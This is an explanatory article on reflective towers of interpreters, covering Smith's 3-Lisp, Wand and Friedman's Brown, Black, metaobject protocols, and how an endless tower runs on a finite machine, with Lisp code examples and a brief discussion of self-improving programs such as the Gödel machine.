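# Reflective towers of interpreters and self-improving programs

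## What is a reflective tower of interpreters, and why might it help a program improve itself?

A reflective tower is a stack of interpreters in which each interpreter runs the one below it and the program at the bottom can read and change the interpreters above. An interpreter is a program that reads the text of other programs and carries it out. CPython does this for Python, and web browsers contain something similar for JavaScript. In ordinary languages, a running program can change its data, and in a few languages its own text, but it can't see what its interpreter is doing or change how it works. In a reflective tower, the program can inspect and change its interpreter, that interpreter's own interpreter, and so on without end.

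Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) set out the idea in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, and built a language around it called 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp. He traced the first hint of the idea to June 1976, when, during a summer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, he tried to describe a language for representing knowledge in that language itself. He gave up the attempt but kept the idea of a system that runs by its own description. Lisp suits this purpose because its programs have the same form as its data, nested lists in brackets, so one Lisp program can easily take another apart. Smith presented the design again in about a dozen pages in a conference paper of January 1984, *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*. Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, described Smith's subject as programs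 that "know about their text and the context in which they are executed".

### What an interpreter holds

Take the Lisp expression `(+ x 3)`. Lisp puts the operation first, so this means x plus 3. Suppose that x has the value 2. To get from the text to the answer 5, an interpreter needs two things besides the expression. It needs an environment, the table that gives each name in a program its current value: here x stands for 2 and + stands for the addition procedure. It also needs a continuation, which is a representation of everything that remains to be done once the current expression has its value. Smith followed this same expression, with x at 2, through the 3-Lisp interpreter. Simplified a little, the steps run like this, and the environment stays the same throughout:

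| Expression in hand | What the interpreter finds | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| `(+ x 3)` | a procedure with two arguments | print the result |
| `+` | the addition procedure, from the environment | get the values of x and 3, add them, print the result |
| `x` | 2, from the environment | get the value of 3, add it to 2, print the result |
| `3` | 3, since a number stands for itself | add it to 2, print the result |
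| none left | 2 + 3 = 5 | print the result |

The expression, environment and continuation together make up the state of the computation. Someone who copied down one row of the table, along with the environment, could switch off the machine and resume from the same point later. They could also change what the program does without editing the text `(+ x 3)`. If they changed the entry for x to 10 just before the interpreter looked it up, the answer would be 13. If they replaced the continuation with "print the word stopped", the addition would never happen.

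### Why a Lisp interpreter in Lisp is not yet reflective

Lisp programmers have long written Lisp interpreters in Lisp. An interpreter written in the language that it interprets is called meta-circular, and it can be very short. *Meta-circular Evaluators & Infinite Towers of Interpreters* (2024), the written form of a talk on Lisp, builds one in about twenty lines. Its rule for addition is

`((+ ,a ,b) (+ (eval a env) (eval b env)))`

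Here `eval` is the interpreter and `env` is the environment. To run an addition of a and b, the interpreter gets the value of a, gets the value of b, and adds them. The rule is circular because it explains + by using +, so a reader who did not already understand addition would learn nothing from it. The rule also names the environment and passes it along, but it never mentions the continuation. While the interpreter works on a, the machinery running the interpreter keeps track of the fact that b is still waiting. Smith called a feature like this "absorbed", and he printed two versions of his meta-circular interpreter, one that absorbs the continuation and a longer one that passes it as an argument. A program can get at its remaining work only if the interpreter's text makes that work explicit.

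A meta-circular interpreter resembles self-knowledge because it is a full working description of a language, written in that language, but it has no connection to the process that is actually running. Suppose a Lisp program sets x to 2 and then calls the talk's small interpreter on `(+ x 3)` with an empty environment. The result is an "Unbound variable" error, because the interpreter has no access to the calling program's x. The programmer can copy x into the interpreter's environment by hand and get 5, but changing that copy leaves the original x at 2.

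*3-lisp*, a web essay that accompanies a revival of Smith's original code, uses machine code to explain the gap. A program that simulates a processor on that same processor has to keep the simulated register R0 somewhere, usually not in the real R0, which it needs for its own work. Simulated memory addresses usually differ from the real ones too. An instruction to do something in the simulator itself would therefore need a systematic way to translate between the two sets of locations, which ordinary interpreters lack.

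Smith noted that a computation run entirely through the meta-circular interpreter gives the same results as a direct run, only more slowly. Mixing interpreted and direct execution fails. This failure is not specific to Lisp, since any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, including itself, without the simulation affecting the machine underneath.

### Smith's three requirements

Smith gave three requirements for a system to reason usefully about its own workings. The system must contain an account of itself. That account must be causally connected to the system in both directions, so that the system's behavior updates the account and changes to the account alter the system's behavior. The system also needs a vantage point far enough back to see itself but close enough to see the details that matter.

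Smith's example is canoeing. You capsize in rapids and swim to shore to work out what went wrong, since you can't do that while upside down in the water. You need to recall what you were doing when the boat went over. A name for yourself or a general description of yourself as a paddler won't help. What you learn must also change how you paddle. In the thesis, Smith has the paddler conclude that he should lean downstream when leaving an eddy, and remarks that the conclusion is worthless if the paddler only smiles at the picture of his improved self and then tips over again.

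Debuggers, which programmers use to stop a program and look inside it, are a familiar example. A debugger reads the machine's records of unfinished procedure calls. These records describe the program's state accurately because the machine runs from them. A debugger can also write to them, so changing the description changes the program. Smith objected that the description uses terms specific to one implementation, and that debuggers have to work around their own records to avoid interfering with themselves. He wanted the same abilities inside the language, in terms that would still apply on another machine.

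Any account a program has of itself describes some things and leaves others out, so the program can access only the parts of its workings that someone chose to describe. 3-Lisp describes itself in terms of environments and continuations, so a 3-Lisp program can access those. Smith noted that it has no access to whatever drives the computation forward, and that a designer could have chosen to expose more or less.

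### How the tower arises

The meta-circular interpreter has almost everything the requirements call for, and Smith derived the tower from it with a short argument. Suppose the user's program runs only through a meta-circular interpreter that explicitly passes along the program's environment and continuation. At any moment, the expression, environment and continuation correctly describe the program's current state. They are also causally connected to the program, because it runs only from them. The program still needs a way to access and use them.

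But the code that breaks in is also a program, with its own environment and unfinished work that it may need to examine. That requires another copy of the meta-circular interpreter to run the first, another to run that copy, and so on. The 1984 paper defines 3-Lisp as the limit of this series, with one kind of procedure added to the interpreter's text. When a program calls such a procedure, the procedure runs one level above the program and receives the caller's expression, environment and continuation as ordinary data.

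Level 0 is the user's program, level 1 is the interpreter that runs it, and level 2 is the interpreter that runs level 1, so "up" means towards higher numbers. When level 0 contains `(+ x 3)`, the level 1 interpreter at some point holds the expression `x` and a table in which `x` is 2. Level 1 is itself a Lisp program with its own variables, say `exp` and `env`, and level 2 keeps the table for those. In level 2's table, the value of `exp` is the expression `x`, and the value of `env` is the whole of level 1's table. An interpreter's hidden state is therefore stored as ordinary table entries one level up.

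Smith argued that a real machine can run an endless stack of interpreters because, at any time, all but a finite number of the levels are only running a copy of the same known text. Those levels carry no information, so the machine can leave them out until they are needed. He also thought it pointless to argue over whether all the levels "really" run at once or a single process moves up and down between them, since the behaviour would be the same either way.

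For example, the 2024 talk uses Black, a later Lisp with a tower, to replace the level 1 procedure that looks up variables. The new procedure adds 1 to a counter before looking up the variable as usual, so it counts every look-up in the user's program. The program's text doesn't change, and `(+ x 3)` still evaluates to 5.

### Access, proposals and acceptance

Reflective towers might appeal to anyone who wants programs that improve themselves. A program in a tower can observe its own execution from inside, including things that appear nowhere in its source text. It can change how all of its code runs by altering one procedure at level 1. It can also alter the part of itself that does the observing and altering, so a program that improves itself can also improve the code it uses to do so. Smith insisted that procedures for reasoning about the interpreter's state must themselves be open to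 description and review, to any depth.

Still, a program needs three separate things to improve itself: access to its own workings, a source of proposed changes, and an acceptance rule, which is a rule for deciding whether a changed version replaces or joins the current one. The canoeist had all three on the riverbank. He remembered what he had been doing, thought of leaning downstream, and judged that this would be better.

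A tower lets a program change its own interpreter, but it doesn't generate ideas for changes or check whether they are correct. For example, the counter in Black might show that a program looks up x a million times. The program could use the tower to install a change at level 1 that looks x up once and keeps the answer. But if x starts as 2 and the program later sets it to 4, `(+ x 3)` will still give 5 instead of 7. The tower would install this faulty look-up just as it would a correct one, and every part of the program that uses x would break. Something has to catch the error, either by working out in advance that the change is safe only while x stays fixed, or by running the new version and noticing the wrong answers.

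Smith warned in his thesis that "the mere ability to reason about the reasoning process" will not by itself produce a system that reflects well; he called that ability a prerequisite. His own reasons for wanting it were more modest. He hoped for systems that could explain how they reached their decisions, take advice, and be easier for people to deal with when they failed. For example, a user might tell a circuit-repair program to check the capacitors first because they break more often than resistors, without anyone having to edit the program's internals. This is a kind of improvement, but a person proposes the change and judges that it is a good one. The 1984 paper demonstrates still more practical uses, namely debugging tools and new language constructs, such as ways of jumping out of a half-finished computation. A programmer can define these constructs in a few lines of 3-Lisp, where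 other languages need them built in. The essay *3-lisp* likewise values the design as a very general way to extend a language.

Researchers at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA made the link to self-improvement explicit almost thirty years after the thesis. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) concerns the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Bas Steunebrink explained how the two subjects fit together in a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had built a programming system called Sleight, chiefly as a platform for a Gödel machine. Sleight descends from the tower languages and gives running code access to its interpreter's state.

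His sketch of that machine separates the three jobs. Sleight provides the access. A routine called Searcher looks for changes to any part of the software, including itself. The machine accepts a change only if there is a proof that it will be beneficial in the long run, by a measure of success fixed at the start. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the technical problem of letting a system inspect itself at any time "can be considered solved". But the Gödel machine was unfinished, and he did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about a running program that contains the prover.

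Researchers have also combined reflection with acceptance rules other than proof. *Bio-Reflective Architectures for Evolutionary Innovation* (Hickinbotham and Stepney, 2016) compares Smith's kind of reflection with biology, where natural selection drives the changes. The paper describes Smith's reflection as allowing unlimited self-modification, with infinite recursion as the drawback.

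## How does a program read and change the interpreter that runs it?

A 3-Lisp programmer defines an ordinary procedure with `lambda simple` and a reflective one with `lambda reflect`. An ordinary procedure receives the values of its arguments, while a reflective procedure runs one level above its caller and receives the unevaluated argument expressions, along with the caller's environment and continuation.

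Smith gives a short example that tests whether a variable has a value yet:

```
(define BOUND
  (lambda reflect [[var] env cont]
    (if (bound-in-env var env)
        (cont '$T)
        (cont '$F))))
```

The square brackets mark lists, and `$T` and `$F` are 3-Lisp's signs for true and false. Suppose that level 0 contains `(bound x)` and that x is 2. The reflective procedure receives the name x, looks for it in the caller's table, and passes "true" to the caller's continuation, and level 0 continues. An ordinary procedure couldn't do this because it would receive only the number 2, and if x had no value, the program would stop with an error before the procedure started.

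Line 18 of Smith's listing of the interpreter makes this possible. When the level 1 interpreter comes to a procedure call, it first finds out which procedure the call refers to. If the procedure is ordinary, the interpreter gets the values of the arguments. It then carries out the operation directly if it is built in, and otherwise runs the procedure's body in an environment that includes the arguments. If the procedure is reflective, line 18 calls it immediately and passes it the argument texts, the environment and the continuation that the interpreter was holding.

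The body of `bound` is therefore part of the level 1 interpreter while it runs. Level 2 keeps track of the body's variables and unfinished work, so the body can work without interfering with the program it is examining. It can have its own variable called `x`, or call further reflective procedures, and the caller's `x` is still 2. Smith wrote that line 18 alone produces the whole tower. Only that line can start a reflective procedure, so every such procedure must accept exactly those three arguments.

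The body can also do something unusual with the continuation. Smith's procedure `quit` never calls it, so all the caller's remaining work disappears. His `scheme-catch` saves it for later:

```
(let [[x 1]]
  (+ 2 (scheme-catch punt
         (* 3 (/ 4 (if (= x 1)
                       (punt 15)
                       (- x 1)))))))
```

The answer is 17. `scheme-catch` saves its caller's continuation, "add 2 and carry on", and runs the inner expression in a table with a new entry, `punt`, which is also a reflective procedure. When the program calls `(punt 15)`, `punt` ignores its own caller's continuation, "divide 4 by this and multiply by 3", and sends 15 to the saved one. The program therefore skips the division and multiplication and adds 2 to 15.

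### Brown's two primitives

Wand and Friedman's language Brown looks like Scheme, a small dialect of Lisp. It does the same with two primitives, `make-reifier` and `meaning`. `make-reifier` takes a procedure of three arguments, usually named e, r and k, and turns it into one that receives the text of its caller's arguments, along with the caller's environment and continuation. `meaning` does the reverse: it takes an expression, an environment and a continuation as data, and starts an interpreter one level down with those three as its live state.

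Reification turns the interpreter's hidden state into data. Wand and Friedman call the opposite step "reflection", but most people use that word for the whole subject, so "reinstallation" is clearer.

Each primitive has a rule. Write ⟦x⟧ ρ κ μ for "run the expression x with environment ρ and continuation κ". The extra item μ is the metacontinuation, a stack of saved interpreter states that stands in for the levels above. An upward arrow marks live state turned into data, and a downward arrow marks data turned back into live state. For a reifying procedure f, with body b and parameters e, r and k, the rule is:

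`⟦(f e₁ … eₙ)⟧ ρ κ μ = ⟦b⟧ ρ₀[e ↦ (e₁ … eₙ), r ↦ ρ↑, k ↦ κ↑] κ₁ μ₁`

Here ρ₀ is the table in effect where the programmer defined f, κ₁ is the top entry of μ, and μ₁ is the rest of μ. A call to f stops the current level, puts its argument texts, environment and continuation into the table under the names e, r and k, and runs the body of f at the next level up, with κ₁ as the continuation.

The rule for `meaning` is:

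`⟦(meaning e₁ e₂ e₃)⟧ ρ κ μ = ⟦x⟧ ρ′↓ κ′↓ (κ : μ)`

The three arguments have the values x, ρ′ and κ′, and κ : μ is the stack μ with κ placed on top. The interpreter saves what this level still has to do, then starts a lower level on x.

Reification takes one entry off the stack and `meaning` puts one on. Friedman and Wand had already modelled reification in 1984 without a tower, but their model had room for only one continuation. A reifying procedure therefore had to start with an arbitrarily chosen continuation of its own. When a program called `meaning` and the new computation then reified itself, the work waiting for `meaning` to finish was lost, whereas the stack keeps it.

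The shortest useful definition in Brown is that of `quote`, which returns a piece of text without running it:

```
(set! quote
  (make-reifier
    (lambda (e r k) (k (car e)))))
```

`set!` gives a name a value, and `car` picks out the first item of a list. Let x be 2 again, and let level 0 run `(quote x)` with the continuation "print the result". By the first rule, level 0 stops and the body `(k (car e))` runs at level 1, where e is the list `(x)`. This list contains the name x, whereas an ordinary procedure would have received its value, 2. Calling k restarts level 0 with the name as the result, so level 0 prints x.

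Wand and Friedman's definition of `if` needs `meaning` as well. With the names `first`, `second` and `third` for procedures that pick out items of a list, it comes to:

```
(set! if
  (make-reifier
    (lambda (e r k)
      (meaning (first e) r
        (lambda (v)
          (meaning (ef v (second e) (third e))
                   r k))))))
```

A programmer can build those three procedures from `car` and from `cdr`, which gives a list without its first item. Suppose b is true, x is 2, y is 5, and level 0 runs `(if b x y)`.

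1. Level 0 stops. At level 1, e is the list `(b x y)`.
2. The first `meaning` starts level 0 on the expression `b`, in the caller's environment, with a new continuation that receives the value as v. The value is true.
3. `ef` chooses between two pieces of text, the name x and the name y. Since v is true, it returns x.
4. The second `meaning` runs x in the caller's environment with the caller's own continuation, which prints 2.

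Nothing ever runs y, which matters if y would delete a file or never finish. `ef` is an ordinary procedure that always receives both alternatives, but here they are unevaluated text, so passing them to `ef` does not run them.

The construct `call/cc`, short for "call with current continuation", lets a program hold its own remaining work as a value:

```
(set! call/cc
  (lambda (f)
    ((make-reifier
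       (lambda (e r k) (k (f k)))))))
```

The outer procedure is ordinary and receives a procedure f. It builds a reifying procedure and immediately calls it with no arguments, only to obtain k. In `(+ y (call/cc (lambda (j) x)))`, with x and y still 2 and 5, k is "add this to 5 and print". The procedure f receives k as j, doesn't use it, and returns 2. Then `(k 2)` restarts level 0, which prints 7.

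Wand and Friedman also describe a case where f does use k, which shows that there are two levels. The body of f is `(cons (k '2) (k '3))`, where `cons` joins two values into a pair, and k is the loop at level 0 that prints a result and waits for the user's next input. In a language without a tower, calling `(k '2)` would discard the unfinished `cons`. In Brown, level 0 prints 2 and waits, while the stack keeps a record that level 1 stopped in the middle of a `cons`. When the user leaves level 0 with the value foo, foo becomes the value of `(k '2)`. Level 1 moves on to `(k '3)`, and level 0 starts again and prints 3. If the user then leaves with the value bar, the `cons` has both its parts, and level 0 prints the pair of foo and bar.

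Programs can also write to the caller's state this way. In Brown, the reified environment r is a procedure that takes a name and returns the storage cell that holds the name's value. Wand and Friedman define `set!` as a reifying procedure that finds a name's cell in the caller's environment and overwrites its contents. They show how to define `lambda` too, so Brown's designer has to supply only names, procedure calls and a few primitives.

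### Adding a construct and replacing a rule

A Brown program that defines `if` in effect adds a line to the interpreter and leaves the existing lines unchanged. Brown's interpreter has three lines, one each for looking up names, building procedures from `lambda` expressions, and applying procedures. All three are Scheme code that Brown programs can't access, since the interpreter is available to them only as the single procedure `meaning`.

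*Duplication and Partial Evaluation* (Asai, Matsuoka and Yonezawa, 1996) gives the example of a programmer who wants the interpreter to print every expression before running it. This would take one extra instruction at the right place in the interpreter's text. A program in Brown, or in the similar language Blond, cannot add that instruction because the interpreter at each level is already machine code.

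Wand and Friedman deliberately limited Brown to keep the language separate from the code that defines it. In 3-Lisp, a program can use reflective procedures to discover nearly all of the interpreter's text, including its variable names. Renaming one variable in the interpreter would therefore, strictly speaking, create a different language, because a program could detect the change. 3-Lisp programs can also change existing rules indirectly. *3-lisp* points out that a reflective procedure, instead of returning control to its caller's continuation, can start a modified copy of the interpreter's main loop, which then runs whatever the user types from that point on.

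Black lets a program replace a rule in the interpreter directly. It has no reifying procedures. Instead it has one construct, `(exec-at-metalevel E)`, which runs the expression E at level 1. The interpreter's own procedures are ordinary variables there, and a program can read them or set them like any others. `base-eval` sorts expressions by kind, `eval-var` looks up variables, `eval-if` handles `if`, and `base-apply` applies procedures. The printing change takes a few lines:

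```
(exec-at-metalevel
  (let ((old-eval base-eval))
    (set! base-eval
      (lambda (exp env cont)
        (write exp) (newline)
        (old-eval exp env cont)))))
```

The new `base-eval` prints the expression and then passes everything to the old one. The rest of the interpreter looks up `base-eval` by name, so the change applies to every part of every expression. When Asai and colleagues ran `(car (cons 1 2))` with a version of this rule, Black printed the whole expression, then `car`, `(cons 1 2)`, `cons`, `1` and `2`, and finally the answer, 1.

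The new rule receives the expression, environment and continuation each time it runs, so Black programs can access the same state as 3-Lisp's reflective procedures. They can also add constructs by extending `base-eval` to recognise another kind of expression. A user can step out of level 0 to inspect level 1, where typing `base-eval` prints the text of the replacement. The system saves level 0's continuation as `old-cont`, and calling `old-cont` resumes level 0 where it left off.

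Asai and colleagues credit an interpreter by Jefferson and Friedman with allowing such replacements before Black did. That interpreter runs copies of itself on top of one another, which makes it very slow, and it would need an infinite stack of copies to offer reflection at every level.

Black's speed comes with a restriction on changes further up the tower. A program can nest one `exec-at-metalevel` inside another and alter level 2, for example to print a message whenever level 1 applies a procedure. A true tower would print messages constantly, since the level 1 interpreter applies procedures all the time. Black prints none for the original level 1 procedures, because they are compiled code that level 2 does not really interpret. The change affects only level 1 code that a user has written, such as the replacement for `base-eval`.

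In *Construction of the Reflective Tower Based on Open Implementations*, Kris De Volder and Patrick Steyaert object to the usual picture of a tower because it suggests that a program that can edit its interpreter's text can change anything. In every implementation they knew of, a change affected the user's program and the code that implemented the change, while the core of the interpreter ran as before. Their own design makes this division explicit. A fixed procedure called `meta` takes a table of keywords, each with a procedure for handling it, and returns an interpreter that understands those keywords. The designer decides in advance what the table can contain, and everything else stays fixed. This approach loses some of the appeal of the endless tower, but a programmer can see at once what is open to change.

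### A rule that stores past results

Replacing a rule is most useful when it improves every program that runs under it. The procedure for Fibonacci numbers gives a simple test. It starts from fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it:

```
(define fib
  (lambda (n)
    (if (< n 2)
        n
        (+ (fib (- n 1)) (fib (- n 2))))))
```

This procedure repeats a lot of work. To compute fib(7), it computes fib(5) twice, fib(4) three times and fib(3) five times. In *Collapsing a Reflective Tower*, Amin measures some of this waste using a version of Black with a level 1 counter for look-ups of n. The counter reaches 102 for fib(7). The run makes 41 calls to `fib`. In 21 of them, n is 0 or 1, and the procedure looks it up twice, once to compare it with 2 and once to return it. In the other 20, it looks n up three times, so the total is 42 + 60 = 102.

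The waste grows quickly as n increases. Computing fib(n) takes 2 × fib(n + 1) − 1 calls, so fib(20) takes 2 × 10,946 − 1 = 21,891 calls.

A program in Black can remove the repetition without touching the text of `fib`. It replaces the level 1 rule for applying procedures with one that keeps a table of past results:

```
(exec-at-metalevel
  (let ((old-apply base-apply)
        (table '()))
    (set! base-apply
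      (lambda (operator operand env cont)
        (let ((hit (recall operator operand table)))
          (if hit
              (cont (cdr hit))
              (old-apply operator operand env
                (lambda (v)
                  (set! table
                    (cons (cons (cons operator operand) v)
                          table))
                  (cont v)))))))))
```

Here `operator` is the procedure the program is calling and `operand` is the list of its argument values. `recall`, a short routine that the programmer also has to define at level 1, searches for an earlier call of the same procedure with equal arguments. If it finds one, the rule sends the stored result straight to the continuation. Otherwise the rule calls the old `base-apply` with a longer continuation, which first stores the result and then carries on as before.

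When a user asks for fib(20), the table is empty, so the old rule runs the body of `fib`. The body calls fib(19), which also goes through the new rule, as do the calls for 18 down to 1. As these calls return, each body makes its second call. The result of that call is already in the table, except for the first one, fib(0). The body runs once for each n from 2 to 20 and makes two calls each time, which gives 38 calls, and the user's own call makes 39. In 18 of the 39, the new rule returns a stored result without running the body.

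The new rule also calls procedures, including `recall`. If those calls went through the new rule too, each search of the table would begin with another search of the table, so no search would ever finish. Black avoids this by giving each level its own set of rules. Level 2 runs the new rule and still has the original `base-apply`.

For `fib`, the change cuts the number of calls by a factor of about 560, and every answer is still right. It works because fib(7) is always 13, no matter when it is called or what happened before. Many other procedures can return different values for the same input.

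A procedure `now` that reads the computer's clock has no arguments, so `recall` treats all calls to it as the same. If the first call is made at noon, it stores 12:00, and `now` still returns 12:00 at three o'clock. A program that waits until one o'clock by repeatedly checking `now` will then wait forever.

A procedure that changes a variable goes wrong in a second way. Suppose that `count` starts at 0 and that a program hands out ticket numbers with

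`(define next (lambda () (set! count (+ count 1)) count))`

Three calls to `next` should return 1, 2 and 3, but under the new rule they return 1, 1 and 1. The body runs only once, so `count` is 1 instead of 3. Any other procedure that reads `count` will get the wrong value, even though its own code is correct.

Some of Black's built-in procedures break in the same way, since `base-apply` handles those as well. `newline` starts a new line on the screen the first time a program calls it and does nothing after that. `read`, which takes input from the keyboard, always returns the first thing the user typed. Two separate calls to `(cons 1 2)` return the same pair, so a program that alters one result also alters the other.

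A program can use the same access to make this rule more careful. Black represents a user's procedure as a list of its parameters, body and environment, so the new rule can read the body before deciding whether to store any results. It could refuse to store them whenever the body contains `set!` or calls a procedure outside a short list of harmless ones. `fib` would pass, since it uses only `if`, `<`, `+`, `-` and itself, while `next` and `now` would fail. The check would also reject many safe procedures, because no program can decide in every case whether another program's result depends only on its arguments. The approval can also go out of date. If someone later redefines `+`, the stored Fibonacci numbers no longer match what `fib` would compute.

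### Meta-objects and metaobject protocols

A rule for applying procedures affects the whole program, which is why one bad rule did so much damage. The kinds of reflection used in everyday programming mostly work on a smaller scale. They grew out of object-oriented languages, in which a program consists of objects that each hold data and respond to certain requests.

Pattie Maes built an early example called 3-KRS. Her paper *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987) extends reflection from languages based on procedures, logic and rules to one based on objects. *Object-Oriented Reflective Metalevel Architectures*, a later overview, calls 3-KRS the first language to combine reflection with objects. Each object in 3-KRS has a meta-object, which holds information about how the object works, such as how it inherits properties and handles requests. For example, an object that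 represents a bank account holds the balance, and its meta-object determines how the account object responds to a request. To trace one account, a programmer gives it a different meta-object, which leaves the other accounts unchanged.

This is very different from an endless stack of interpreters, but it fits Maes's definition in *Computational reflection*, where reflection is what a system does when it reasons about itself and possibly affects itself by doing so. It also divides the interpreter's job among many small pieces, each of which a program can change separately.

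A metaobject protocol is a published interface for changing parts of the system that runs a program. The best-known one belongs to CLOS, the object system of Common Lisp. The classes in a CLOS program are themselves objects, and a fixed set of procedures creates instances, reads their fields and chooses the code that handles each request. A programmer can define a new kind of class with its own version of one of these procedures, such as one that counts every time the program reads a field. The new version applies only to classes of that kind. The protocol documents which parts of the system programmers can change, much as De Volder and Steyaert wanted, but programmers can't change anything the designers left out.

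Ducasse's *Reflective Programming and Open Implementations*, a lecture course at the University of Bern, covers CLOS and Smalltalk under two headings, introspection and intercession. Introspection is a program's ability to examine itself, and intercession is its ability to change how its own code runs. Everyday languages usually offer more introspection than intercession. A Java program can get any object's class and list that class's methods, but it has few ways to change what a method call does. Python allows somewhat more intercession. If a class defines `__getattribute__`, Python runs that method whenever the program reads an attribute of one of the class's instances. Python has no such hook for looking up local variables.

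Python also has a more limited version of the rule that stores past results. When a programmer writes `@functools.cache` above the definition of a procedure, Python stores the results of that procedure only. This reduces the 21,891 calls to `fib` to 39. A procedure that reads the clock still gives the same wrong answers as before if it is cached, and Python gives no warning.

*reflective-towers*, by the GitHub user namin (2021), links to working versions of the tower languages 3-Lisp, Brown, Blond and Black. Readers can try most of them in a web browser.

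## How can an endless tower run on a finite machine?

A finite machine can run the tower because, as Smith argued, all but a finite number of the levels only run the interpreter's own text, so the machine can skip their work. Normally it can skip every level from 2 upwards. When the user's program calls a reflective procedure, the machine can no longer skip level 2, because that level then has some of the user's code to run.

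*The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières and Smith, 1984) describes the best-known method of skipping the work. The paper calls a level "boring" if it runs only the interpreter's own text. A program's degree of introspection is the smallest number m such that every level above m is boring. The expression `(+ x 3)` has degree 1, since only level 1 runs anything else. `(bound x)`, which calls Smith's reflective procedure for testing whether a variable has a value, has degree 2, because level 2 runs the body of `bound`.

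Some programs have no finite degree. An example is a reflective procedure that does nothing but call itself:

`(define climb (lambda reflect [args env cont] (climb)))`

Each call runs one level above the last, so the program climbs forever. Des Rivières and Smith compared this to an ordinary procedure that calls itself without end. Nobody expects an implementation of recursion to finish such a program, and they required an implementation of the tower to finish only programs of finite degree.

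### Shifting up and down

Suppose a programmer already has a conventional implementation, G, that correctly runs any program of degree 1. Standard techniques can produce G, because 3-Lisp without user-defined reflective procedures is much like Scheme. To run a program of degree 2, the programmer can have G run the text of the 3-Lisp interpreter, and have that interpreter run the program. G then has only degree 1 work to do. In general, a program of degree n needs n − 1 copies of the interpreter's text between itself and G.

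Usually nobody knows a program's degree before running it. G could start by assuming degree 1. If it then met a reflective procedure it couldn't handle, it could restart the whole computation with one more copy of the interpreter between itself and the program. If the program had already printed something or read from the keyboard, G would need a record of those exchanges to replay them silently. This would work for every program of finite degree, but it would repeat a lot of computation, and after a single reflective call the rest of the program would run through the extra interpreter.

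Des Rivières and Smith's version of G avoids both problems. When G reaches a reflective procedure, it shifts up by constructing the state that level 2 would have had if it had been running from the start, and continues from there. When the user's code at level 1 returns control to the standard interpreter, G shifts down and again runs level 0 directly. Ordinary Lisp systems do something similar when compiled and uncompiled procedures call each other, entering the interpreter for uncompiled procedures and leaving it for compiled ones.

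G keeps a short list of any continuations it has saved for the levels above the one it is working at. The list ends with the number of the first level G has not yet created. Here is how the list changes when a user runs `(bound x)` twice. k₂ is level 2's continuation, "print the result and read the next input".

| Event | Level whose work G is doing | List |
|---|---|---|
| The user types `(bound x)` | 1 | `[2]` |
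| G meets the reflective procedure, creates k₂ and shifts up | 2 | `[3]` |
| The body of `bound` calls the caller's continuation, and G shifts down | 1 | `[k₂, 3]` |
| The user types `(bound x)` again, and G shifts up with the saved k₂ | 2 | `[3]` |
| G shifts down as before | 1 | `[k₂, 3]` |

The list doesn't grow when the program calls `bound` a thousand times. With `climb`, the number at the end goes from 2 to 3 to 4 and so on, and G creates each level only when the program reaches it.

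Shifting down is riskier than shifting up, because user code may have left unfinished work at the higher level. Des Rivières (1983), in an earlier summary of the work, warned of a "time bomb" that goes off after the implementation has stopped tracking a level. For example, a reflective procedure might run the interpreter on an expression and then print "finished" when the interpreter returns. Before shifting down, G saves the continuation that contains the printing step. The continuation isn't needed until the lower level returns a result, and at that point G shifts up and uses it.

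G also has to check whether a procedure belongs to the standard interpreter. In des Rivières and Smith's code, it compares the procedure's parameters, body and environment with those of the standard procedures, and checks that the arguments are plausible. If a user has copied the interpreter's main procedure and changed one line, the comparison fails, and G runs the copy step by step like any other user program. The change therefore takes effect, but the programs the copy interprets run more slowly.

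Choosing what to recognise took some trial and error. According to a June 1984 draft, it is enough to shift down on calls to `normalise`, the interpreter's main procedure. But a note beside the argument records that the code ran properly only once G also shifted down on the interpreter's own continuations. In the finished scheme, every procedure in G ends by calling another and never returns, so a programmer can translate the whole program into a loop in a conventional language.

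### Why tail recursion makes this cheap

To shift up, G needs an expression, an environment and a continuation for the level above. It already has the first two, since they come from the procedure it is about to call. The continuation is harder to supply because it has to match what level 2 would have been in the middle of doing.

Suppose that the short meta-circular interpreter whose rule for addition is `(+ (eval a env) (eval b env))` is running `(+ (+ x 3) 4)` and has just reached x. Level 2 now has to store two unfinished additions, one waiting for the value of 3 and the other for the value of 4. If the user's program were nested a hundred deep, level 2 would have to store a hundred unfinished additions, and G would have to reconstruct all of them from the state of level 0.

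The 3-Lisp interpreter has no such backlog at level 2. It records the unfinished additions in the continuation that it passes as an argument, so they are ordinary data at level 1. Its main procedures call one another only as their last step, and because 3-Lisp is tail-recursive, these calls add nothing to the remaining work. Des Rivières and Smith illustrate this with `(f (g x))`. The interpreter must keep track of the pending call to f while g is running, but once it calls f, nothing is left pending.

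Together, these properties mean that level 2 has the same continuation every time level 1 enters one of its main procedures. If no user code has run at level 1, that continuation is the one level 2 started with, "print the result and read the next input". Otherwise, it is the one G saved when it last shifted down. Either way, G can supply it immediately, however complicated the program at level 0 is.

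Asai (2011) later built a tower in Scheme whose visible interpreters don't pass continuations explicitly, which makes them easier for users to read and change. His earlier attempt didn't shift between levels correctly. He fixed this by storing continuations as records that the system can inspect, and looking at the top record.

### The tower as a mathematical object

Des Rivières and Smith showed how to build a tower, but a working program doesn't by itself define what a tower is. Wand and Friedman wanted a definition that didn't rely on reflection to explain reflection, so they used denotational semantics, which assigns each piece of a program a mathematical function as its meaning.

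For an ordinary language, the function that gives the meaning of expressions has the type

`Exp → Env → K → A`

It takes an expression, an environment and a continuation, and produces an answer. Wand and Friedman added the metacontinuation as a fourth input:

`Exp → Env → K → MK → A`

The type of a metacontinuation follows from what happens when a program calls a reifying procedure. The procedure's body has to run one level up. Its text and environment are known, but it still needs the continuation and metacontinuation that are waiting there. A body in this condition is a function of type K → MK → A, which Wand and Friedman call a thunk and write as θ. A metacontinuation waits for a thunk and produces an answer, so

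`MK = (K → MK → A) → A`

The operation `meta-cons` builds a metacontinuation from a continuation k and another metacontinuation mk:

```
(define meta-cons
  (lambda (k)
    (lambda (mk)
      (lambda (theta) ((theta k) mk)))))
```

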